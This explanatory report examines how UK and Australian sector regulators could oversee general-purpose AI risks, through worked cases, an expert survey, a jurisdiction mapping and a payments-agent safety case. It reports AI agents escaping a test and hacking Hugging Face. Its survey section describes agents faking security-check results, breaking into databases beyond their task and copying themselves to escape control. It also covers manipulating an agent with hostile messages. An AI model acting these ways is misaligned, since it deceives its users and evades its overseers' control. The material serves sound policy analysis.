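# What sector regulators need in order to oversee AI risks outside their expertise

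## General principles, sector regulators and general-purpose AI

Sector regulators are public bodies that supervise one industry, such as banking or medicines, or one kind of harm, such as injury at work. In the United Kingdom and Australia they also do much of the public oversight of artificial intelligence, because neither country has a general AI law. The UK government asks its existing regulators to apply a short set of general principles to AI, each in its own field. This is a form of principles-based regulation, in which the state describes the outcome it wants in general terms, firms choose how to achieve it, and the regulator judges whether the result is good enough.

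That judgement is hardest with general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known example. The same model can draft a bank's letters, summarise a patient's notes and help a criminal write software for breaking into a network. Parliament set up few of these regulators with hacking in mind.

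### The UK framework

The framework in its present form comes from a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament that March. The idea was older. As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK policy, ministers had leaned since 2018 towards governing AI at the point of use and through existing regulators. The white paper added five principles for those regulators to work from:

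- Safety, security and robustness. An AI system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, and the organisations responsible for it should keep identifying, assessing and managing its risks. Regulators may have to make firms test their systems regularly.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. The people concerned should be able to find out when, how and why an organisation uses an AI system, and to understand how it reaches its decisions, to a degree that matches the risk. Regulators are among those people, since they need the information in order to apply the other four principles.
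- Fairness. A system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes. Each regulator works out what that means in its own field.
- Accountability and governance. Organisations that supply or use AI should oversee it effectively, and it should be clear who answers for what at each stage from design to use.
- Contestability and redress. People whom an AI decision harms, or puts at material risk of harm, should have a way to challenge it where appropriate. The government added that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress for the time being.

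The government issued the five principles on a non-statutory basis and left their application to the regulators' discretion. Regulators still enforce existing law, such as the Equality Act or the rules on medical devices, and use the principles to work out how that law applies to AI. They cannot fine a firm for breaching a principle alone; the firm must also have broken an existing rule.

Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator under that duty would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Even this would have mattered, because some regulators had told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles at all. In their formal reply to the consultation in February 2024, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers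 kept the principles non-statutory to preserve adaptability and promised to review the matter. Labour took office that summer and has kept the arrangement. In spring 2026, the UK still had no dedicated AI law or single AI regulator, according to *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

The other founding choice was to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. The UK government argued in the white paper that risk depends on the setting. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is fairly low-risk even inside critical infrastructure, and a chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop does not need the controls that a similar chatbot would need in medical diagnosis. If the setting determines the risk, the people who know the setting should judge it, and ministers thought that a new cross-sector AI regulator would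 only bring "complexity and confusion". They also wanted regulators to consider what is lost when AI goes unused, in healthcare for instance, which also requires knowledge of the sector.

This is a good argument in many cases. When a program misses tumours on a scan, the harm occurs in a hospital, and a medical regulator understands the consequences far better than a general AI authority would. The argument gets weaker the further the harm occurs from the setting the regulator knows.

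### The regulators

Some of the regulators supervise an industry. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers can withstand losses and disruption, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines and oversees medical devices, some of which are now software. Ofcom covers broadband, telephone and many online services, Ofgem covers energy, and the Civil Aviation Authority covers flying.

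Other regulators deal with one kind of harm in whatever sector it occurs. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) deals with injury and illness at work, the Information Commissioner's Office with the misuse of personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority with anti-competitive conduct and unfair treatment of consumers, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission with discrimination. All these bodies normally do some mix of writing guidance, looking at records, investigating complaints or accidents, and taking action against firms that break the rules. Several also license firms or products, and the HSE sends inspectors to workplaces.

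The government asked a number of regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April 2024, including how their current ability to deal with it compared with what they thought they needed. CMS lists the resulting strategies and guidance from most of the bodies above, and warns that regulators may not be consistent in how or when they enforce. One mechanism for consistency is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which Ofcom, the FCA and the data protection and competition authorities formed in 2020 to share practice and avoid duplication, as Ritchie and colleagues note. But regulators' starting points were uneven, and the government acknowledged in the white paper that some had only limited capacity and limited access to AI expertise.

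### One model, many products

The company that builds a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is its developer. An organisation that uses the model in a product or service is a deployer. The developer trains the model on a very large amount of data, then either sells access to it over the internet or publishes it for anyone to download. Often a software company builds a product on the model, and a bank, hospital or warehouse buys that product, uses it and answers to its own regulator for the results. Government documents often call such a model a "foundation model" because other companies build on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

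Suppose three organisations use the same model. A bank uses it to help decide loan applications, a manufacturer builds it into software that sorts patients by urgency, and a warehouse operator uses it to plan shifts and direct vehicles. The PRA and FCA will want to know whether the bank can explain and control its lending decisions, and whether it can keep operating if the model becomes unavailable. The MHRA will want to know whether the software sorts patients accurately enough to be safe. An HSE inspector will want to know whether the warehouse plans put workers in the way of vehicles.

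These are different questions, but the answers depend partly on the same facts about the model: how often it makes things up, how easily an outsider can get it to ignore its instructions, and whether a recent update changed its behaviour. The developer is most likely to have this information, and none of these regulators ordinarily supervises the developer.

The UK government conceded much of this in its 2024 response. It said that a flaw in one model could cause harm across the whole economy, and gave the example of a biased model used in both healthcare and recruitment. It accepted that general-purpose systems do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit (the firms, activities and harms over which it has legal authority). It also accepted that regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against developers, and that deployers may be badly placed to identify or reduce the risks.

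In one of their worked examples, which uses invented companies, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a UK software company. The tool is built on a model that a foreign developer trained on biased employment records. A rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable, though it did not cause the fault and probably had no means of finding it.

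UK ministers still maintain that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, repeated this position in a written answer in February 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers have become slightly less confident since then. In September, a government spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be ..." as reported in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that should help it find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill had not yet passed at the start of December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

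Australia made a similar choice in its National AI Plan of December 2025. Under the plan's chapter on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, existing agencies and regulators remain responsible for finding and addressing AI harms in their own fields, and a new AI Safety Institute (the Australian AISI) is to advise them and test models. The chapter separates "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it, from "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the system. The institute is to look at both, while the regulators judge uses and harms in their sectors. The EU went further and legislated for the models directly. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it regulates the development of frontier AI as well as its use, which the UK has so far declined to do.

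### Three kinds of AI risk

The most familiar risk comes from AI that supervised firms use themselves. The white paper gives the example of a lender whose credit-scoring tool, trained on incomplete or biased data, leads it to offer people different terms according to race or gender. The technology may be new to the regulator, but the regulator knows which firm is responsible, has authority over it, and can see from its lending records who got which terms.

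Regulators must also consider attackers' use of AI against those firms. The UK government warned in 2023 that language models let hackers with little technical skill run phishing campaigns, sending deceptive messages that can deliver malicious software. The regulator has authority over the targeted firm but not the attacker. It can ask whether a bank's defences are adequate, but the answer depends on what attackers can do with the models now available to them, and an estimate of that can go out of date within months.

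AI systems can carry out cyberattacks without a criminal directing them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long series of steps on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Miller recounts in *Cyber security*, a comment piece for the broadcaster LBC.

AI can also help someone cause harm outside any supervised firm. The 2024 response mentions that a malicious user might use a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds. The gravest case is help with a biological weapon. The person asking may work alone, with no connection to a bank, a hospital or a regulated workplace. The key measure is uplift, which is how much the model raises that person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with what they could do without it, for example by using textbooks and search engines. Firms' compliance records will not show this uplift.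 Scientists at the MHRA may understand the biology better than almost anyone in government and still have no firm to inspect.

These categories can overlap. If an intruder takes over a bank's AI customer-service agent and uses it to move money, the same event involves both the bank's own use of AI and an attack on the bank. The UK government instead classifies risks by how they come about, as societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks (those that arise as AI systems act with less human control). It is at least as useful for a regulator to know whether there is a firm it can compel to act.

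The five principles fit AI inside supervised firms best. Under them, a system should work reliably and treat people fairly, and someone should be accountable for it. But a model that writes effective attack code for a criminal is, in one sense, working reliably. Regulators can read the word "safety" in the first principle broadly enough to cover this case, but they have to make that interpretation themselves.

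### What a regulator needs

Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, powers, information and access that let a regulator reach a sound judgement and enforce it. In the white paper, the government named three barriers that might stop regulators from applying the principles: the scope of their remit, insufficient powers and insufficient capabilities. Remit comes first, because a regulator with no authority over the firm or the harm in question can do little more than advise, even if it has excellent engineers.

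An information power lets a regulator require a person or company to hand over documents, data or explanations on matters within its remit. This works well when someone has already recorded the facts. The government acknowledged in 2024 that developers do not always know what a general-purpose model can do before they test it, so they may not have recorded the facts a regulator needs. Getting those facts requires a capability evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can complete a simulated attack on a computer network.

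To run one, an outside body needs testing access, meaning terms that settle when it may test, how deeply, and with which safeguards on or off. Safeguards are a developer's measures to stop misuse of a model, such as refusals, filters and account checks. Testers need them on to learn what an ordinary user could obtain, and off to learn what the model could do for someone who had got round them. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that UK regulators have no power to test AI systems before release, or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks (summarised in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*).

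Designing the tests and interpreting the results also takes technical staff and the money to pay them. The government set aside £10 million for regulators' AI capabilities in 2024. A regulator can borrow expertise as well, from outside auditors or from a technical authority, a specialist public body that advises regulators on a subject without regulating it.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the nearest thing the UK has to a technical authority for frontier models. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test the most powerful models before and after release and to carry out safety research. It sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's government has since abolished (TLT, 2026). UK AISI has no regulatory powers. In November 2026, a Commons select committee that wants a separate statutory regulator observed that the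 institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). A bank supervisor can ask the institute how much a new model would help an attacker, but the institute cannot make the developer provide the model.

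## Which AI risks fall within a sector regulator's remit

Parliament usually defines a regulator's remit by something concrete, such as a firm that needs permission to trade, a product on sale, a place of work or a kind of information. A company that wants to take deposits must get the PRA's authorisation, and the PRA can then supervise nearly everything that might make the company fail, including its software. The MHRA's authority over software depends on what the maker intends it for. An app sold for diagnosing skin cancer is a medical device, but a general chatbot that people ask about their moles normally is not. The HSE has authority over employers, who owe a duty of safety to their workers and anyone else affected by the work. The Information Commissioner's Office can investigate almost any organisation, but only over how it handles personal data.

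In practice, regulators with these remits get involved after an organisation has started using the AI. That is often early enough, because a rule about outcomes applies whatever technology people use. *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), a paper from the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, gives an example. European officials worried that someone might use AI to generate inaudible sounds that keep truck drivers at the wheel for too long. Australia already limits truck drivers' driving hours, so this use would be illegal there without any rule about AI.

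Non-binding guidance also carries weight when it comes from a firm's existing regulator. A bank that ignores its supervisor's advice on AI can expect the supervisor to raise it at their next meeting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers five documents on AI from financial authorities, including a UK statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. None is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions come from a body that can enforce what it recommends.

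A financial supervisor has authority only over licensed firms, and the duties it enforces are triggered by events that lawmakers anticipated. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model can fail without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, in which case there may be no duty to report the failure to anyone, however serious the consequences.

### An attack on a bank

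Suppose a British company runs a general chatbot on a model it rents from an American developer. A criminal subscribes, poses as a security tester in his prompts, and uses the chatbot to find a weakness in a high-street bank's network and write code to exploit it. He empties some accounts and copies customers' records.

The bank is the victim, and three regulators have authority over it. The PRA and FCA can ask whether its defences were adequate, make it improve them and fine it if it broke their rules. The Information Commissioner's Office can investigate how well the bank protected the records.

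No regulator has authority over the criminal. He has committed an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, so he is a matter for the police and the National Crime Agency, if they can identify him and he lives somewhere they can reach.

The chatbot company answers to regulators on other matters. The Information Commissioner's Office can check how it treats subscribers' data, and the Competition and Markets Authority can act if it misleads subscribers. Depending on how the service works, Ofcom may also have authority over the chatbot under the Online Safety Act 2023, which deals with illegal content and content that harms children. None of these laws limits how much help a chatbot may give an intruder. The FCA has no authority here because the company sells no financial service.

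The developer is in much the same position. The Information Commissioner's Office can ask whether it trained the model on British people's data, and the competition authority can examine its deals with other technology firms. Financial regulators could reach it only if the Treasury designated it a "critical third party", which the Treasury can do when a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The regulators could then set rules for the services the developer sells to financial firms. Those rules would help if the bank itself ran on the developer's model and the model went down, but they wouldn't cover the criminal's subscription, because it is not a service to a financial firm.

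The regulators mostly have authority over the bank, although the chatbot company and the developer were better placed to prevent the attack. The PRA can order the bank to strengthen its defences, but it has no authority to limit how good the developer's next model is at breaching them.

### A question about a pathogen

Suppose a man with no laboratory or licence asks a chatbot to help him grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. This time the chatbot's American developer is also its deployer.

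In Great Britain, the HSE oversees laboratories that work with dangerous microbes, and a laboratory must notify it before using them for the first time. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who keeps listed pathogens must also tell the Home Office, and the police can inspect the security of the premises. These powers apply to the organisms and the places where they are kept, so they do not cover someone who has no pathogens and is typing questions into an AI system at home. The MHRA has no authority over that person either, because they are not making or selling a medicine.

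If someone uses a chatbot to help him develop a biological weapon, the police could arrest him under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, which makes it a crime to develop or acquire a biological agent for hostile purposes. But they would first have to know about him, and the chatbot's developer is most likely to notice him. The Information Commissioner's Office can ask how the developer stores the conversation, but no sector regulator can limit what the chatbot tells him or require the developer to find out before release what it would tell him.

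The biggest difference from the bank is that the victims, if he succeeded, would be members of the public. A supervisor with no authority over an attacker or his tools can still make a bank strengthen its defences, but the public has no equivalent defences for a supervisor to inspect. The UK Health Security Agency would respond to the outbreak, but from his first question until he obtains an organism, no sector regulator has authority over the risk.

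### The Australian stress test

Two invented cases are weak evidence of how common such gaps are. Australia was debating the same question in 2025. The Productivity Commission had called on the government to pause its plans for mandatory AI "guardrails" until someone had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. That August, Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on long-term risks, offered an answer with an expert survey, the AI Legislation Stress Test.

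The survey asked 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security or law about five threats. "Unreliable agent actions" occur when an AI agent does its task incompetently, such as by making up the results of security checks it claims to have run. "Unauthorised agent actions" occur when an agent competently does something the user did not ask for, such as breaking into a database to complete a piece of market research. "Open-weight misuse" is the misuse of models whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards. "Access to dangerous capabilities" covers help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Loss of control" means a system escaping its developer's control, for instance by copying itself.

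The method came from the UK government's national risk assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by the survey's own team. For each threat the experts judged how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm would be if it came. Moderate harm began at nine deaths or A$20 million in costs, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and severe harm at 201 deaths or A$2 billion. Anything above 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion counted as catastrophic. "Likely" meant a chance of 55 per cent or more. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cybersecurity, gives these results:

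| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely within five years | Significant or worse harm if the threat occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

Only a third of the experts thought harm from access to dangerous capabilities was likely, but they made it their top policy priority because 42 per cent expected the harm to be catastrophic if it occurred. In Australians for AI Safety's press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Greg Sadler, the lead author, said nobody disputed that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. He complained that nobody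 was in charge of the general-purpose models, not that sector regulators were failing at their own work.

The figure of 78 to 93 per cent describes only the views of this panel of 64 experts, who were not a random sample. People who already worry about AI risk are probably more willing to spend time assessing it, and several of the named contributors work professionally on AI safety or governance. That does not make them wrong, and it would be odd to survey people who knew nothing about the subject. Good Ancestors chose the threats and ran the survey while campaigning for a particular answer. It also helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, which had already rated the parties in the 2025 federal election on whether they supported an AI Act and an AI safety institute, as that group's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports.

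The survey asked about five threats that cut across sectors by design, so it is not surprising that the experts found no sector regulator covering them. "Inadequate" could mean that no regulator has authority, that one has authority but lacks staff, or that the law is fine but nobody enforces it, and these problems would need quite different remedies. The bar for moderate harm is also low for a whole country, since a single large fraud could cost A$20 million. The comparisons with other dangers are shaky too. The survey's team wrote in The Strategist that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, but forecasters can estimate the rate of pandemics from centuries of records and have nothing similar for loss of control.

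Later evidence supports some of the panel's concerns. Less than a year after the survey, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which fits the definition of an unauthorised agent action almost exactly. Another expert survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also found serious concern about weapons and cyberattacks. Its experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 per cent even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. According to MIT FutureTech, each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, which is a finer measure than choosing a single level. The survey did not cover the adequacy of the law, and the two surveys are not fully independent, since an MIT FutureTech researcher contributed to the stress test.

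*Australia's official plan for AI safety*, an article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, reaches a related conclusion on legal grounds. It argues that complex and partly autonomous systems make it very hard to assign liability under existing rules, and notes that Australian courts have heard almost no test cases. The government has nonetheless dropped its plans for dedicated AI laws, according to Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms*, though it later created the safety institute that the campaigners wanted. "Current measures" in the survey therefore means those of August 2025.

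The survey is fair evidence that informed people saw a gap, but someone has to read the rules to find out whether it exists.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues reviewed law and policy in nineteen countries or territories and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China because these host the companies that build frontier models. Five researchers searched statutes, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test AI or check claims about it, prohibitions and the monitoring that supports them, and duties to report serious incidents.

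A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a recognised type, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it. When a complete search found nothing, the team recorded the absence as a finding. The team used a language model, Claude Opus, to find many of the provisions and suggest classifications. A researcher then checked every entry against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

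The team found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and very few of those apply to the company that builds the model:

- Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six are binding, and two of these six require the company that built a model to evaluate it. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's framework law. (The paper's abstract credits only the EU with such a duty, which does not fit its own detailed count.)
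- Binding duties on developers to assess risk across the whole economy exist in the same two places.
- Three binding provisions require developers or other providers to report serious incidents, and all three are European.
- Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 13 forbid a harmful result and 24 forbid a capability, meaning something a system is able to do whatever anyone uses it for. One prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerns the capability to mount cyberattacks.

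The documents most relevant to a regulator's remit are the quarter that govern a single field, such as finance, health or elections. They contain 97 provisions. Four of these are about testing the model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Three come from Singapore's health authorities and one from the UK's competition authority.

The team counted 44 provisions for the UK, twelve of them binding. All twelve are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is consistent with the two invented cases. Those cases also showed that data protection law applies to developers, but the count excludes it because it covers every company that handles personal data.

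The mapping is a working paper and has several limits. The team left out defence and national security, where a state might well keep its rules on biological weapons and where many of the documents are secret. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well. They counted what documents require and did not check whether anybody complies. Japanese officials' guidance, for instance, is not binding, but companies generally treat it as an order. The UK's place in the sample is also debatable. The team classed it as hosting no frontier developer, but Google DeepMind has its head office in London under an American parent, so UK ministers may have more influence over a frontier developer than the classification implies. The paper also came out of a programme at Arcadia Impact, whose head of AI safety contributed to the Australian stress test. The two studies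 therefore come from overlapping groups of people, though the mapping depends much less on anyone's opinion.

### Regulating uses or models

The finding that few rules apply to the model is a criticism only if rules ought to apply to it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that mostly they should not. They start with older AI that does one job, such as scoring job applicants, borrowers or tenants. These tools raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation wherever people use them, so one set of rules can sensibly cover them all. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the concerns depend on the task. It may include unsuitable material in a children's story, invent a precedent in a legal document, or write computer code with security holes.

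A rule for the model as a whole cannot account for the details that make each of these uses risky. It can cover only what all uses share, chiefly technical properties such as the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to measure, but they are poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would rather regulate uses and their effects, and look along the whole chain of events behind each harm for places where a constraint would work.

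The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. South Korea sets its threshold ten times higher and adds two further conditions. A model that falls between the two thresholds is officially a systemic risk in the EU but not in South Korea, even though its capabilities are the same in both.

The Productivity Commission came to a similar view on economic grounds. It argued that nobody can properly weigh the costs of regulation against harms that are still speculative, and recommended waiting to see which uses develop and whether they are more dangerous than what people would do without AI. Schwab and colleagues report a practical objection from the policy analyst Anton Leicht, that countries without frontier developers have little leverage over American companies, particularly while the US government resists foreign rules. He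 argues that these countries would do better to govern how their own organisations deploy the models.

These arguments are strong for most uses of AI but weakest for the man with the pathogen. Waiting makes sense when a mistake is small or correctable. The Commission itself said that existing law on negligence and consumer safety may be enough where harms are "reversible and compensable", but the harms of an epidemic are neither. Regulators can test a capability before release, but they can act on a use only once someone has attempted it.

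Some dangers do not depend on any one product, and the case for rules on the model itself starts with these. Schwab and colleagues leave open whether the law should place separate duties on models, but when choosing which documents to include, they treated two risks as inherent in advanced general-purpose capabilities: a model's significant help towards weapons of mass destruction, and humans' loss of control over a system. Every product built on a model inherits the capabilities fixed in training, but a regulator who examines one product may never see them. The Commission's own comparison with cars also supports some rules for developers. Governments license drivers and set standards for manufacturers because each can control different risks. Sadler used the same comparison in the press release from Australians for AI Safety, saying that holding Australian businesses responsible for faults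 inside a model is like telling motorists to install their own airbags.

Who is asking matters even for capabilities that seem dangerous in any context. A vaccine laboratory may need the same knowledge of a virus that a terrorist wants, and a bank's security team will want a model that is good at finding weaknesses. For these capabilities, however, there may be nobody after the developer who both knows the context and answers to a regulator. In medicine, a hospital does both, but no such institution is involved when a person acting alone asks a chatbot about a pathogen.

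The case for regulating AI developers directly is stronger for biology than for hacking, because supervisors can at least require banks to defend themselves against hackers. Under the approach that Wang and colleagues recommend, the state can still control access to dangerous organisms, however a person learned to grow them, but this offers protection only as long as obtaining the organisms remains the hard part.

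A law could place a duty on developers that covers only a few of a model's capabilities. But someone would have to decide how much help from a model is too much, and none of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect.

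## How a general principle becomes a requirement that can be checked

When neither the law nor a principle specifies how safe an AI system must be, the regulator has to decide. The first of the UK's five AI principles, "safety, security and robustness", leaves nearly everything to the regulator. In its white paper, the UK government suggested due diligence, technical standards and testing, but did not specify how much testing is enough or which failures matter most.

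### Rules, principles and supervisory expectations

A rule requires or forbids a specific act, whereas a principle states only an aim. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of motorways, where the law could set a limit of 70 miles per hour or tell people to drive at a reasonable speed.

A supervisory expectation falls between the two. It is a regulator's published account of how it thinks firms should meet a rule or principle, and it does not bind them by itself. The UK financial authorities' May 2026 statement on frontier AI is an example.

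Rules themselves vary. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, separates "bright line" rules, which have a single measurable test, from detailed rules with lists of conditions. Suppose a payments firm has a filter that holds suspicious payments, and wants an AI agent to talk to the customers affected and release the payments that seem genuine. A regulator could express the same aim in any of these forms:

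| Form | How it might read |
|---|---|
| Principle | An AI system that can move customers' money must be safe, secure and robust. |
| Supervisory expectation | We expect firms to test such a system against attempts to manipulate it, before they switch it on and after every significant change. |
| Bright-line rule | An AI system must not release a held payment of more than £250. |
| Detailed rule | An AI system must not release a held payment of more than £250 unless the customer has paid the same recipient in the past year, has passed a second identity check and has not changed address in the past month. |

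Anyone with the firm's payment records can check the bright-line rule. But a criminal can split £1,000 into four payments, and the firm will still have complied. The detailed rule fits its purpose more closely, but every added condition gives people something else to argue about or get round. Black thinks that beyond some point, more precision makes a rule less certain. She recommends a mixture, with principles to cover the gaps and detailed rules where they help.

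Principles require more expertise from a regulator's inspectors than specific rules do. Whoever chose the £250 limit had to know something about fraud and about how AI agents fail, but the inspector who enforces it needs only the records. Under the principle, the inspector has to make that judgement himself at each firm, often about a system he has never seen before. In Black's example from workplace safety, an official can tell a reluctant firm that the rule requires fire doors of a certain size, and there is little to discuss. If he tells the firm what he thinks "a safe system of work" requires, the firm can disagree, and he will need to know enough to win the argument.

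A regulator that doesn't know enough to write a good rule can still issue a principle, but it will need much of the same knowledge later, when it inspects.

### From principle to decision

Suppose the FCA has to decide whether the payments firm may use its agent. It would rely on duties that already bind the firm, such as the duty to manage its risks adequately, and use the AI principle to interpret those duties. It could then work through five steps.

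1. Interpret the principle for the sector. For this firm, "safe" mostly means that customers' money does not go to criminals. "Secure" means that an outsider cannot take control of the agent, and "robust" means that it still works when customers write unclearly or the developer updates the model. The MHRA would read "safe" quite differently, because it would be thinking of patients.
2. State what the firm must be able to show. Nobody can check whether an agent is robust in general. The FCA can check whether it releases fraudulent payments more often than the staff who used to do the job.
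3. Decide what evidence counts. This might include test results, payment logs, contracts and records of past incidents. The tests should cover the whole agent, with its real access to payments, and not just the model inside it. Standards can help here. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its *EU AI ACT & UK AI Principles Navigator*, suggests several for this principle, including international guides to testing AI systems and managing their risks. But a firm could follow a guide to testing and still have an unsafe agent, and no international standard can tell the FCA how much fraud is tolerable.
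4. Judge the evidence. The FCA has to decide whether it supports the firm's claims, and how wrong those claims could be.
5. Choose a remedy. The usual advice, as Black describes it, is to negotiate first and apply heavier sanctions if the firm still does not comply. For an AI system the options might run from a request for more tests, through a limit on what the system may do, to an order to switch it off and a fine.

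The second step is easy to skip, but a regulator that skips it will reach the fourth step with test results and no agreement on what the tests were meant to determine.

### Safety cases

A firm can set out its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument has one main claim, smaller claims that together support it, and evidence for each smaller claim. The firm has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

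The safety case comes from industries where accidents can kill many people at once, such as nuclear power and chemicals. In the UK its best-known use is on offshore oil and gas platforms. An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Schuett and colleagues suggest that AI developers might have to submit a safety case before they release a new frontier model. However, offshore engineers can draw on decades of accident records and a good understanding of how gas and steel behave, while AI developers have little comparable to either.

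A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

A reader can find the weak step by looking for the claim that would most weaken the conclusion if it were false, and then asking where its evidence came from. The firm may have tested an older version of the model, or tested it without the tools it now has. The testers may have lacked the skill to find a failure, or had reasons not to look very hard. A careful generalist can ask about all of this, but will find it much harder to notice that the firm has left out a danger altogether, because that requires knowing how systems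 of this type usually fail.

### A payments firm's safety case

Suppose the payments firm claims that, for the next six months, its agent is safe enough to release held payments of up to £250. It defines "safe enough" as making no more mistakes than staff do and losing no more than £20,000 in a day. These figures are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A. A separate payment system blocks any release above £250, and all releases once the day's total reaches £20,000. | System settings and a log of trial payments | Non-specialist, by trying to release £251. A specialist must check that the agent has no other route to the money. |
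| B. Staff can switch the agent off within ten minutes and take over its work. | A timed drill and the staff rota | Non-specialist |
| C. The agent releases fraudulent payments no more often than staff do. | In 4,000 past cases, the agent released 12 fraudulent payments and staff released 16. | Non-specialist for the counts and dates. Specialist for the comparison. |
| D. Nobody can manipulate the agent by sending it messages. | A contractor sent 300 hostile messages and none worked. | Specialist |
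| E. The agent will go on behaving as it did in the tests. | The developer has agreed to give 30 days' notice before it changes the model. | Non-specialist for the contract. Specialist for whether a change matters. |

The evidence for claim D is weaker than it sounds. When none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. (Under the "rule of three", the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence after no successes is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.) At that rate, a criminal who sent 1,000 messages would succeed about ten times. This estimate also assumes that criminals write the same sort of messages as the contractor, whereas real attackers learn from their failures and tell each other what works. A specialist would want to know how skilled the contractor was and whether it could adapt its attacks during the test.

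Claim C has a similar problem. A difference between 12 and 16 could easily be chance, so the agent may really be slightly worse than the staff. The past cases also date from before any criminal knew that an AI system would read the messages.

Claim A limits the damage if claim D is false, because the agent can release only £20,000 a day even if someone has fooled it completely. But none of the five claims covers how the firm would detect an attack. If an attacker took the full amount every day for three weeks, customers or the firm would lose £420,000, yet each day's loss would fall within the firm's own definition of "safe enough". A reader with no training in AI can spot this gap by following the argument and asking what happens next.

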